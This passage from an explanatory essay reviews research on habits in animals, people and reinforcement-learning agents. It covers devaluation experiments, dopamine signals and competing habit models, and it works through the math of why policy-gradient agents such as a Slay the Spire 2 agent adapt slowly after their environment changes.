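Dyna's weakness is that replay takes time. When Russek and colleagues allowed too little replay, Dyna failed every test, just like a plain model-free learner. They also used replay to update a successor representation. This combination found the equivalent of the cake in the cellar after 10,000 replayed steps, and even with too little replay it could handle a simple drop in a reward's value.

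The table compares the four learners in the house. Each discovers the change locally, without walking there from the hall.

| Learner | What it stores | The snack loses its worth | The passage moves | A cake appears in the cellar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Values | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Successor representation | Expected visits, and rewards | Adjusts at once | Misses it | Misses it |
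| Dyna | Values, and a model for replay | Adjusts after enough replay | Adjusts after enough replay | Adjusts after enough replay |
| Full look-ahead | A model | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |

### Which changes people catch

Rats sometimes keep working for food they no longer want, but people given simple tests of this kind usually adjust at least partly. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers traditionally treated both adjusting to a changed reward and adjusting to a changed route as signs of model-based learning. But someone who relies on a successor representation should adjust to a changed reward much better than to a changed route, so testing both could help show how people adjust.

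Momennejad, Russek and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 58 people each played 20 short games. Each game began with two sequences of three pictures, one sequence ending in a larger reward than the other. The players rated their preference between the two opening pictures, then saw the sequences again from the second picture onwards. In eight games the experimenters had swapped the two rewards, in eight they had swapped the final pictures along with their rewards, and in four they had changed nothing. The players then rated the opening pictures again, without having seen them since the change.

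Swapping the rewards and swapping the sequence should each reverse the players' preference. A model-free learner would miss both changes, and a learner using full look-ahead would handle both equally well. The players' ratings moved in the right direction after both swaps, but significantly further after the reward swap. The players also took longer to answer after the sequence swap, as one would expect if they had to do extra calculation.

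In the second experiment, 115 people made real choices as they moved through the rooms of an online castle. The analysis excluded 27 who had not learned the best routes. The rest made one final choice at the entrance. Their odds of switching to the newly better door were about 2.2 times as high after a change in reward as after a change in which rooms they could reach.

To test whether people simply find rewards easier to learn than routes, the experimenters put a large new reward in a room the players had learned to avoid. The players did about as badly as when the route changed, as the successor representation predicts.

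Still, after each kind of change, the players' odds of switching were at least ten times as high as when no switch was needed, so they must have had some other way of adjusting. A mixture of the successor representation and full look-ahead matched the average results, but it had two adjustable parameters while the simpler models had one, and replay might produce a similar pattern. The experiments provide better evidence that people store predictions about where they will end up than they do about how people correct those predictions.

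In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto looked for signs of replay. Students first learned that button A led to a green screen and button B to a blue one. They then learned that A itself paid 2 cents and B paid 1, and came to choose B about 12% of the time. Next, they started directly from the coloured screens and found that choices on the green screen paid 1 or 2 cents, while choices on the blue screen paid 10 or 25. Finally, they chose between A and B again, without seeing what they earned.

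Students who had no distractions now chose B 56% of the time, compared with 41% for those who had to count tones while learning about the coloured screens. In another experiment everyone counted tones, and a three-minute rest with piano music before the final choices raised the figure from 40% to 54%. Dyna predicts both results, because distraction leaves less capacity for replay and rest provides more time for it. Counting tones during the final choices made no detectable difference, which suggests that the students were not looking ahead much at that point.

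B was the wrong choice because the final choices were rewarded only for the first step, where A still earned more. An agent looking ahead correctly would have kept choosing A. The result makes sense if replay had raised the stored value of B and the students used that value where it didn't apply. Some students may have misunderstood the task, but more explicit instructions did not change the finding about distraction. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that other models could probably reproduce their results.

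### Why store values at all

Full look-ahead does best in the table partly because the house is small enough to search completely. With four possible actions at each step, there are over a million sequences of ten steps. An agent with stored values compares only four numbers at each step. Daw and colleagues point out that an agent can search only part of the tree, but it may then miss rewards or dangers in the part it skips. An agent can also stop the search early and use stored values for the remaining steps, as AlphaZero does.

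Look-ahead also takes mental effort that people could use for something else. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment with a laboratory game in which players choose a spaceship, which usually flies to one of two planets, and then choose an alien that may give them treasure. When players had to remember two numbers while playing, a model of the game had almost no influence on their choices.

They might not have lost much by relying on stored values. Kool and colleagues had earlier simulated players of the same game, from purely model-free to purely model-based, and found no systematic difference in how much they earned. People who relied more on a model didn't earn more either. Kool and colleagues propose that people weigh the extra reward they expect from looking ahead against the mental effort it takes. On this view, using stored values is sensible as long as changes are rare or mistakes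 lose little reward.

Model-free values also have the advantage of not depending on an accurate model. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will predict all ten steps of a sequence correctly only about 60% of the time. A stored value avoids this buildup of errors because it is learned from real trips, although it may still be inaccurate if the agent has made few trips or the world has changed. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain compares how uncertain the two estimates are and relies on the more certain one.

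### When the model is out of date

Looking ahead also fails if the model it relies on is wrong. If a flatmate empties the fridge while the person is out, a careful planner will walk to the kitchen just like someone acting on habit. The planner does better only after looking inside, because they need to see the empty fridge just once to adjust, whereas the model-free agent may need eleven visits.

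Sutton tested Dyna agents in small mazes that changed. In one test, he gave them 1,000 steps to learn a short path, then blocked it and opened a longer one. Agents that combined Dyna with Q-learning took about 800 steps to find the new path. A version with a separate actor and critic earned almost no reward in the remaining 2,000 steps. Some of the delay came from Dyna's gradual updates, and a full search would have replanned sooner. But planning could not have revealed the new opening before the agent went there.

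A change for the better can be harder to notice. In another test, the agents spent 3,000 steps learning a long path before Sutton opened a shortcut and left the old path as it was. Two of the three agents never found the shortcut. Their models still had a wall where the gap now was, so further planning only confirmed the long path. Since that path still worked, they never met an error that could have corrected their models.

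The agent that succeeded received a bonus for trying neglected actions. The bonus was proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the number of steps since it had last tried the action, so it eventually retried even moves that had run into a wall. The extra exploration slightly reduced its reward before the shortcut opened, and in a maze that never changed, it would eventually have earned less total reward than the same agent without the bonus.

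## What experiments on animals and people show about habits

A rat can keep pressing a lever for food it would refuse to eat, and a person makes the same mistake when they walk to the kitchen for a snack they no longer want. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied such mistakes mainly with two tests. One makes the outcome less desirable, and the other makes the outcome just as likely without the action as with it.

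### Making the food undesirable

*Outcome devaluation* begins with a hungry rat learning to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away, feeds the rat pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few pairings, the rat dislikes the pellets. Control rats get the pellets and the injections at separate times, so they still like the pellets. Both groups then get the lever back, but pressing it now produces nothing. The experimenter also offers free pellets to check that the first group refuses them. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) call this check a standard control in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*.

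The lever produces no pellets during the test because a rat that pressed and tasted a disgusting pellet would have a prediction error, and even a model-free learner would soon stop pressing. Without pellets, a rat can hold back only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. A model-free learner cannot do this because it has only a stored value for pressing. All the rats gradually press less when nothing comes out, so the relevant measure is the difference between the groups.

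In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson gave hungry rats one kind of food for pressing a lever and another kind regardless of what they did. They then used illness to give some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, the first group pressed it less than the second. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. An older theory held that reward only strengthens a link between a situation and a response. Such a link contains no information about the food, so the theory could not explain why the first group pressed less.

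Adams reported in 1982 that this sensitivity depended on how much training the rats had. After 100 rewarded presses, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than controls did, but after 500 they pressed about as much. This is the *overtraining effect*, and psychologists usually interpret it as a goal-directed action turning into a habit.

How readily habits form depends on the type of training as well as the number of rewards. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that habits form faster on an interval schedule, where the first lever press after a delay brings a reward, than on a ratio schedule, where a reward comes after a number of presses. Pressing faster brings few extra rewards on an interval schedule, so the rat gets weaker evidence that its pressing matters. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods don't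 seem to form habits at all.

The predictability of the reward also affects whether a habit forms. In experiments that Thrailkill and colleagues published in 2018, rats could earn pellets only while a tone was on. The rats formed a habit when every tone brought food, but when half the tones brought none, they were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,050 rewards.

In this test, the evidence for a habit is that two groups don't differ, which is hard to establish with a few animals. Watson and colleagues add that a rat could look habitual because it was confused or was trying other actions once the pellets stopped. The length of the test can also affect the result, since both groups almost stop pressing after long enough without pellets.

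### Giving the food away

*Contingency degradation* leaves the food as desirable as before. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of a pellet in any second when it presses the lever and no chance when it doesn't. The experimenter then starts to deliver free pellets, so that there is also a 5% chance in every second without a press. The difference that pressing makes has fallen from

$$0.05 - 0 = 0.05 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.05 - 0.05 = 0$$

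A goal-directed rat presses less, because it can get the same food without the effort, while a habitual rat keeps pressing. In a harsher version, *omission training*, the rat gets pellets only if it doesn't press, so it loses food each time it presses.

Unlike the devaluation test, this procedure lets the animal experience the new rules as they apply to the lever. A theory of habit must therefore also explain why the animal is slow to learn from that experience.

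### Separate circuits in the brain

Brain damage can make behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed, depending on where it occurs. Most of these experiments concern the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. Watson and colleagues report that rats with damage to the *dorsomedial* striatum (the part nearer the midline) behave habitually when they would normally be goal-directed. Rats with damage to the *dorsolateral* striatum (the part further out) stay goal-directed when they would normally form a habit. Two neighbouring regions of the rat's prefrontal cortex differ in a similar way.

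Overtraining does not seem to erase what the rat knows about the food. In 2003, Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a prefrontal region, in overtrained rats, and the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Gremel and Costa trained mice to press the same lever for the same pellets in two settings, with a ratio schedule in one and an interval schedule in the other. The mice were goal-directed in one setting and habitual in the other.

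These experiments are good evidence that two circuits can control the same action, but they don't show whether the habit circuit stores a value, a tendency to act or a count of past actions.

### The more certain system takes control

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the habit circuit stores model-free values, the goal-directed circuit predicts the outcomes of actions, and the circuit with the more certain estimates controls behavior. This can explain why behavior shifts from goal-directed to habitual with training.

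Look-ahead needs less experience, so its estimates are more certain at first. But an incomplete search introduces errors that more training doesn't remove, while stored values start out very uncertain and keep improving with training.

Suppose, for illustration, that after $n$ visits the stored value has an uncertainty of $1/n$ and look-ahead has an uncertainty of $0.25/n + 0.02$, where the 0.02 comes from the search itself. After 10 visits, the uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.045, so look-ahead controls the choice. After 100 visits, they are 0.01 and 0.0225, so the stored value controls it. The switch comes at visit 38. For an action closer to the reward, the search is shorter and less error-prone. If it adds only 0.005, the switch comes after 150 visits. A rat's trip to the food tray should therefore stay goal-directed for longer than its lever press.

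In *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2018) list several other rules the brain might use to choose between habit and planning, including how reliable each system has been and whether planning is worth the effort. They also point out that evaluating both systems takes a lot of computation. A habit would save very little of it if the brain had to finish planning before deciding to ignore the plan.

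### What dopamine adds

The 2005 proposal was appealing in large part because it fit findings about dopamine. When a reward arrives unexpectedly, dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a short burst. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, the dopamine they release in the striatum strengthens connections that were active just before the reward. This closely resembles the actor's update, in which a prediction error changes the agent's tendency to repeat what it just did.

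Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, recorded dopamine activity in mice that had to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when a choice brought a reward and dipped when it did not. The dopamine response to the sound dropped at first and then grew with training, as a critic's prediction error would once the sound began to predict reward.

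This is strong evidence that the brain computes something like a critic's error, but it doesn't show that habits are stored values, because the same error could train a policy that stores no values. Dopamine may also drive learning about things other than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats learning to predict neutral cues without reward. In both regions they studied, release followed errors in predicting those cues as well as errors in predicting reward.

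### Overtraining people

The overtraining effect has been much harder to produce in people, but a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues did find it. Volunteers pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days did not.

In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extended training. Pool and colleagues then ran a larger study across several laboratories, and again longer training did not reliably produce habits. Watson and colleagues note that about a third of the participants in that study responded much more for the snack they still wanted than for the one they no longer wanted, while the other two thirds responded about equally for both. The average over everyone was still significantly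 goal-directed, so the usual analysis would have missed the larger group. An exploratory finding was that people with more worry and discontent became insensitive to devaluation sooner.

People may form habits in these experiments and then override them, because noticing that the experiment has entered a new phase gives them a good reason to stop and think. Hardwick and colleagues therefore limited thinking time in a 2019 experiment. Participants practised pressing particular keys for particular symbols, and the experimenters then changed some of the pairings. People who had practised for several days often pressed the old key when they had to respond within a fraction of a second, but could press the new one if they had a little longer. So the failures to find habits after overtraining are better evidence about how easily people override a habit in the laboratory than about whether they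 have one.

### Are habits stored values?

A model-free learner behaves like a habitual rat in the devaluation test, but not when the contingency changes. Habitual rats keep pressing when free pellets are added, and also in omission training, where pressing brings no food. Pauli and colleagues explain that free pellets sometimes arrive while the rat is grooming or standing up, so a model-free learner should come to value those activities and press less. In omission training, its stored value of pressing should fall quickly.

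One possible fix is to lower the learning rate as the world proves stable. With a learning rate of 0.2, five unrewarded presses bring a stored value below a third of its starting point. With a rate of 0.02, it takes 55 presses. Another fix is to let repetition strengthen an action even without a prediction error. This gives up part of the original idea, because some of the habit no longer comes from reward.

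Differences between people raise another difficulty for the idea that habits are model-free values. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had 90 people earn gold and silver coins in a two-step choice task that distinguishes model-based from model-free learning. They then said that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind were worthless. Each response still cost a cent, and participants no longer saw what they won. The people who cut back most on responding for the worthless coins had relied more on model-based learning in the task. If habits were model-free values, one might also expect strong model-free learners to cut back least, but the experiment found no such relationship.

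The theory of stored values could still fit this result if everyone in the experiment had learned similar values and differed mainly in how well they could override them. That is possible, but then the result doesn't support the theory. Several rival accounts explain habits without stored values, and they differ on how a wasted trip to the kitchen affects the habit.

### Repetition without values

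*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes two laws that the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed more than a century ago. The *law of effect*, which became a foundation of reinforcement learning, is that animals repeat actions that were rewarded. The less well-known *law of exercise* is that they repeat actions they have taken before, regardless of reward.

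Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, turn the second law into a model. Each action in each situation has a habit strength $H$, which moves towards 1 when the agent takes the action and towards 0 when it takes another:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha_H\,[\,x_a - H(s,a)\,]$$

Here $x_a$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest. Reward doesn't appear in the formula. A separate value-based system learns which actions are worth taking, and the habit comes to favor whichever action the agent takes most often.

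Suppose the habit strength for the kitchen door is 0.9, with $\alpha_H = 0.2$. The snack is now worthless, but the person goes to the kitchen anyway. Repeated trips like this would eventually lower a model-free value, but this one raises the habit strength to 0.92. The habit strength falls only when the other system sends the person to the study, and three trips there in a row lower it to 0.47. On this account, disappointment weakens a habit only indirectly, by giving the person a reason to do something else.

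Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, simulated an agent choosing between two actions. For 1,000 trials, action A produced a reward half the time and action B never did, and then the reward probabilities swapped. The value-based system soon favoured B, but the habit still favoured A until the agent had chosen B consistently for a long time.

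When an action turns out exactly as expected, an actor trained by a critic barely changes, while a habit based on repetition keeps getting stronger. The results of *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* fit the repetition theory. The study varied how often people made a response separately from how valuable the response was. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and these habits had little to do with the value-based measures of habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* fitted models to people's choices and also found that repetition alone explained how they learned habitual sequences.

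Miller and colleagues also note that in brain imaging studies, model-free and model-based values appear in largely the same regions, mostly those that animal experiments link to goal-directed behaviour. That is surprising if model-free values underlie habits.

Researchers who explain habits by stored values can accept a tendency to repeat actions and still argue that reward plays the main role, since many reinforcement learning models already include such a tendency. They can also point out that repetition cannot discover which action is good, so some other process must choose well first.

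### Errors in predicting actions

The bracketed term in the formula for $H$ is a prediction error about the action instead of the reward. If the agent predicted with probability 0.9 that it would take the kitchen door and then takes it, the *action prediction error* is 0.1. If the predicted probability was 0.2, the error is 0.8.

Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal with these properties in the tail of the striatum, its rear part. The signal rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and it hardly responded to reward. It shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and changes in their speed or turning did not explain this. When the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal for the same movement grew again. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change it.

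They then used light to trigger dopamine release in this region as the mice chose. The stimulation did not bias the choice on that trial, but the mice gradually became more likely to make the same choice for the same kind of sound. Stimulating at the time of the outcome had no such effect.

In a simulation, a system with only action prediction errors never learned the task, because it kept repeating its initial random choices. A value-based actor and critic learned it, and adding the action-based system made learning faster. Control seemed to shift between systems in a similar way in the real mice. Inactivating neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect grew consistently once the mice chose correctly more than 65% of the time.

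In *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, Collingwood (2025) fitted several models to these recordings and found that action prediction errors explained them better than reward prediction errors did. A habit model of this kind also fitted the data from most participants in the experiment with limited thinking time. The mouse result reuses data from the same mice, so it supports the interpretation of the signal but is not an independent replication.

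The value-based account still has a role, since the mice needed reward to find the right action. The recordings also cover how mice learn to respond to sounds, not whether they keep working for food they no longer want. The recordings make a value-free learning signal in the brain quite credible, but Greenstreet and colleagues leave its exact contribution to habits for future work.

### Habit plus working memory

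People who seem to learn gradually from reward might instead be using working memory and forming habits. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants. In most of the datasets, people learned which of three keys went with each picture, in blocks of two to six pictures. They could remember what had worked when a block had two pictures, but had to rely more on some slower kind of learning when it had six.

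Mistakes were informative because every picture had two wrong keys, and a model-free learner should avoid the one that had failed more often. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, they showed no detectable tendency to avoid that key in four of the five datasets that included this condition. In two datasets, people making late mistakes were more likely to press the wrong key they had already pressed more often.

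Collins explained this with a fast but limited working memory and a slow habit process that treats "correct" and "incorrect" feedback alike. Suppose each key's stored value and habit strength both start at a third, the learning rate is 0.2, and someone presses the same wrong key three times. The key's stored value would fall to 0.17, but its habit strength would rise to 0.66. The habit process would learn nothing useful alone, but working memory steers people towards good choices, so those usually become habits. In a simple task with two options, the result can look just like model-free learning.

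Other evidence suggests that memory explains some of the behavior attributed to gradual learning. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* examined programs that an AI system had written to predict people's choices among four options. In the best account, the latest reward from a chosen option replaced that option's old value, as in working memory.

Collins considers several defences of the idea that people learn model-free values. These values may form in the brain but have little influence in tasks like these. A model combining working memory, habit and model-free learning could reproduce the pattern of errors, though it fitted the data worse overall. When people choose again much later, without feedback and with nothing left in working memory, their choices look like those of a standard reinforcement learner. The experiments are evidence against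 model-free learning as the main explanation of behavior in these tasks, but they don't rule it out.

### A planner that looks habitual

Garrett and colleagues question the devaluation test. Their simulated rat always plans ahead and stores no model-free values, yet it can still press a lever for food that has made it ill.

This rat assumes that different rules may apply in different situations, and it works out which experiences belong together from features such as the surroundings and whether there is a lever. If it decides that the illness and the lever pressing belong to different situations, it updates only the rules for the situation in which it got ill. When it is back at the lever, it looks ahead using the old rules, in which pellets are pleasant, and presses.

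In the simulation, the rat had 30 trials of lever pressing before its food became linked with illness. It then pressed much less than controls if the illness happened where it had trained, but no less if the illness happened elsewhere. Real rats had shown the same pattern. After overtraining, the simulated rat also became insensitive to the food's link with illness, perhaps because more experience made it surer that the lever's rules applied only when a lever was present. It could still refuse the pellets when offered them directly. Experimenters had taken such refusals as proof that a rat that kept pressing was not looking ahead.

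This account and the stored-value account differ on whether it matters where the rat learns of the change. A planner that learns about the illness in a setting it recognises as the lever's should stop pressing at once. The setting makes no difference to a model-free learner unless the experience changes the value of pressing. Garrett and colleagues' account has more trouble with the lesion results, because it doesn't by itself explain why damage to one part of the striatum makes an animal goal-directed. A defender of stored values could accept that some, but not all, apparent habits are really planning with the wrong rules.

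Habits might also be whole sequences of actions that a planner starts. In Watson and colleagues' example, someone sets out for work meaning to stop at the dry cleaner's, but once in the car drives straight to work. They chose to drive, but didn't evaluate each turn. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) use this idea to predict that a habitual first action should tend to be followed by a habitual second one. Storing a separate value for each action would not link them in this way.

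### A simple default

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, propose that habits exist because simple behaviour generalises better. Their artificial agent has two neural networks. One produces a default policy $\pi_0$, and the other produces the policy $\pi$ that the agent actually follows. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi|\pi_0)]$$

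The first term is the expected reward. $L(\pi_0)$ measures how complicated the default is, and $L(\pi|\pi_0)$ measures how far the agent departs from it. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much these penalties matter.

Suppose the default takes the kitchen door 90% of the time, but the snack there is now worthless and going to the study is worth 0.3. An agent that takes the study door 90% of the time gains 0.24 in expected reward over the default, and its departure from the default is about 1.76. The gain outweighs the penalty for departing only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.14. Otherwise the agent does better keeping its usual behaviour, even though its full policy could respond to the change.

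In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent had to go to, and it indicated one place more often than the other. The default network learned to ignore the cue, although it received the same inputs as the other network. When the researchers disabled the other network, the agent always went to the place that was cued more often.

This theory predicts that habits will lose information that takes a lot of capacity to encode and rarely changes the best action. Repetition alone would also favour the common action, but it wouldn't explain a preference for simpler rules. The theory is compatible with reward-based learning because reward trains both networks, though it doesn't need a separate store of habit values. So far, the simulations are better evidence that this arrangement could produce habits than that the brain uses it.

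### What carries over to artificial agents

Even if animal habits turn out not to be stored values, the argument for brittleness still applies to artificial agents, because it depends on how those agents choose. The overtraining effect applies to them less well. A rat seems to start out goal-directed and, with practice, lose its sensitivity to what the outcome is worth. A purely model-free agent has no goal-directed system, so it fails the devaluation test as soon as it has learned to prefer the kitchen. Stopping its training early would leave it with a weaker preference, but would not make it sensitive to what the snack is worth.

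Human habits are also a poor guide to how a model-free agent responds when an expected reward doesn't come. If repetition strengthens human habits, repeating an action strengthens the habit even without a reward, whereas unrewarded repetition eventually weakens a value or policy trained on reward. An engineer could still create the human kind of habit by training a network to imitate all its past choices, including the ones that failed.

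Garrett and colleagues' result applies to testing artificial agents. An agent that keeps going to the kitchen may be looking ahead, but using rules that no longer apply there. Before concluding that the agent doesn't look ahead, a tester should introduce the change in the setting where it will choose, without letting it practise the choice.

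## Why a habit can persist while training continues

A devaluation test keeps the agent from learning about the change through practice, but many artificial agents continue training after their world changes. For them, the second premise of the argument for brittleness implies only a delay, because stored values and tendencies change once the agent experiences errors. The old behaviour should eventually stop, but this can take a very long time, mainly because an agent with a strong habit rarely tries anything else.

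### When the rewards swap

Suppose each door now leads straight to its reward, so the person makes one choice per visit. During training, the kitchen has a snack worth 1 and the study has nothing. Then a flatmate permanently moves the snack to the study.

Let $p$ be the probability of taking the kitchen door. Training adjusts a single number, the log-odds $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, in the direction that raises the average reward. A small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so the gradient of the average reward is

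$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{kitchen}} - r_{\text{study}})$$

The difference in brackets is 1 before the swap and −1 after it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the person is equally likely to choose either door ($p = 0.5$), but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The policy therefore changes about 25 times more slowly at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$, in either direction.

The table assumes a learning rate of 0.2 and updates that follow the gradient exactly.

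| Probability of the kitchen door | $p(1-p)$ | Updates to reach it from 0.5, or to return from it to 0.5 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 540 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 5,060 |

After the swap, the gradient at every value of $p$ has the same size as before but the opposite sign. The policy therefore retraces its path at the same speed, and returning to indifference takes as long as the original training did. For most of that time, the probability changes little. Starting from 0.99, it takes about 475 updates to fall to 0.9.

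Longer training also makes the habit last longer. It doesn't have this effect in an agent that compares stored values, because once the kitchen's value has settled at 1, more training doesn't change it.

With three or more actions, the delay can be worse. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) show that each action's tendency changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, so a good action that the agent almost never takes gains very slowly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1, which the policy initially takes with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is 0.149, so the best action's tendency grows at $0.01 \times 0.851 = 0.0085$ and the second-best's at $0.05 \times 0.751 = 0.038$, over four times as fast. The policy moved towards the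 second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. When the best action started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy was close to the best one after 100 updates. An agent that gives up an old habit may therefore pick up another mediocre one before it learns the best action.

### The outdated critic

An agent learns from the trips it actually makes. Subtracting the critic's estimate of the hall's value doesn't change the average update, but it changes how much each trip contributes to it.

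Suppose $p$ is 0.99 when the snack moves. The critic still values the hall at 0.99, so a trip to the empty kitchen has an advantage of −0.99. This moves $\theta$ towards the study by $0.99 \times (1-p) = 0.0099$, before multiplying by the learning rate. A trip to the study earns 1, only 0.01 more than the critic predicted, and also moves $\theta$ by 0.0099. Once the critic has learned that the hall is worth 0.01, a kitchen trip has an advantage of only −0.01 and a study trip has an advantage of 0.99.

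| Critic's estimate of the hall | Push from one kitchen trip | Push from one study trip | Kitchen trips' share of the average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (outdated) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| 0.01 (correct) | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 1% |

The average push is 0.0099 per visit in both rows. Almost every visit contributes a little with the outdated critic, but with the correct one nearly all the learning comes from a trip that the person makes once in a hundred visits.

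The first phase is short. If the critic's learning rate is 0.2, twenty disappointments bring its estimate down to about 0.01 and lower the probability of choosing the kitchen door from 0.99 to 0.9899. One later trip to the study lowers it about twenty times as much as those disappointments combined, but there is an 82% chance that the person makes no such trip in the first twenty visits.

An outdated critic can also strengthen the wrong habit. Suppose the kitchen's snack becomes worth 2 and somebody puts one worth 3 in the study. The critic still predicts about 1, so each kitchen trip yields more reward than predicted, which makes another one more likely. The average update still favours the study, but only because of the rare trips there.

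Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this effect in *Beyond variance reduction* with pairs of baselines that produced equally noisy updates. Their agents chose among actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and started out strongly favouring the one worth 0. With a baseline half a unit above the least noisy baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. With a baseline half a unit below it, some runs settled on the action worth 0.7, because almost any reward was better than expected and the agent repeated whatever it had just done.

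These agents used *natural policy gradient*, which divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so rare actions produce very large updates. In a two-action version with a very low baseline, between 5% and 22% of runs converged on the worthless action, depending on the step size. Chung and colleagues proved a more favourable result for the ordinary update, so a long delay is a more realistic concern there than a permanent trap. A learned value is also a fairly safe baseline. According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), it can ensure that even natural policy gradient reaches the best policy, perhaps more by reducing early commitment to one action than by reducing noise.

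### A card game with real updates

A two-door policy has one adjustable number. To see what happens in a large network, Wang and colleagues followed SpireZero, their *Slay the Spire 2* agent, through two real updates to the game and published the results in November 2026. They trained six copies with PPO, one for each playable character. Because a random seed fixes each game, they could replay the same games before and after an update. They could also undo individual rule changes to measure their effects.

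The first update changed 57 cards, 69 items and 35 monsters. The agents were only partly trained, with win rates between about 40% and 60%, and the update lowered their win rates by up to 10 percentage points. For a character called the Ironclad, nearly the whole drop came from one card, *Forgotten Ritual*. The card had always given the player energy, which is used to play other cards. After the update, it gave energy only if the player had removed another card from the fight in the same turn. Restoring the card's old rule recovered all 10 points.

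Three to five hours of further training restored the agent's performance, using about 3% of the experience it had needed to learn the game from scratch. It still played the old version as well as an agent trained only on that version. But it had stopped taking the new card and won in other ways instead of learning to use the card properly.

The second update mostly affected another character, the Fool, whose win rate fell from 55% to 21%. This time the loss was spread across 40 rebalanced cards, each accounting for no more than a few points. After 300 million more decisions, the agent had regained only 10 of the 34 lost points, no faster than it had first learned the character. It stopped taking several cards that the update had weakened, but it still almost never took eight of the 12 cards that the update had strengthened, which it had also almost never taken before.

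It makes sense that an agent can work around one bad card more easily than forty, but this compares two updates that affected different characters by different amounts. The evidence about abandoned options is stronger because Wang and colleagues then reversed a single change and observed the effect.

Before the first update, the Ironclad agent took *Forgotten Ritual* in three of every four opportunities. After the update, that rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. Wang and colleagues then restored the original rule. The adapted agent had 156 chances to take the card and never did. With further training, it still did not take the card for roughly 200 million decisions. The recovery began with the few occasions when the game itself put a copy in the agent's hand during a fight. The rate took 400 to 500 million decisions to reach half its former level, more than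 ten times as long as it had taken to halve.

The two-door policy has a similar asymmetry. Falling from 0.75 to 0.375 takes 35 exact updates, because the agent still tries both doors often. Climbing back to 0.375 takes about 530 updates from 0.01 and over 5,000 from 0.001. SpireZero's network is far more complicated, and its result covers only one card with one character, but the slow return is what we would expect from the $p(1-p)$ factor.

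### Avoiding what has become safe

Wang and colleagues compare this result to the *hot-stove effect*, which Jerker Denrell and James March described in human learning in 2001. A cat that has burned itself on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too, so it never finds out that they are harmless. Similarly, someone who underrates an option avoids it and gets no evidence that they are wrong, whereas overrating an option leads them to keep choosing it and discover the mistake.

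Suppose a café serves meals worth 2 on half of all days and 0 on the others. People whose first meal is good keep coming and learn that the average is 1. People whose first meal is bad never return, so they keep believing it is 0. The average belief is therefore 0.5, even though each person's belief fits the meals they ate.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias remains even if a bad impression only makes people try the option less often. This case applies to most trained policies, which rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero.

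Fear can produce the same pattern. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that had learned to expect a shock about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then turned off the shocks and simultaneously let the animals jump over a barrier to safety. Over the next 20 trials, the animals jumped sooner and sooner, although staying put would have been harmless. They kept jumping for many more trials before the habit faded, and by about 270 trials they were again waiting past the time when the shock used to come.

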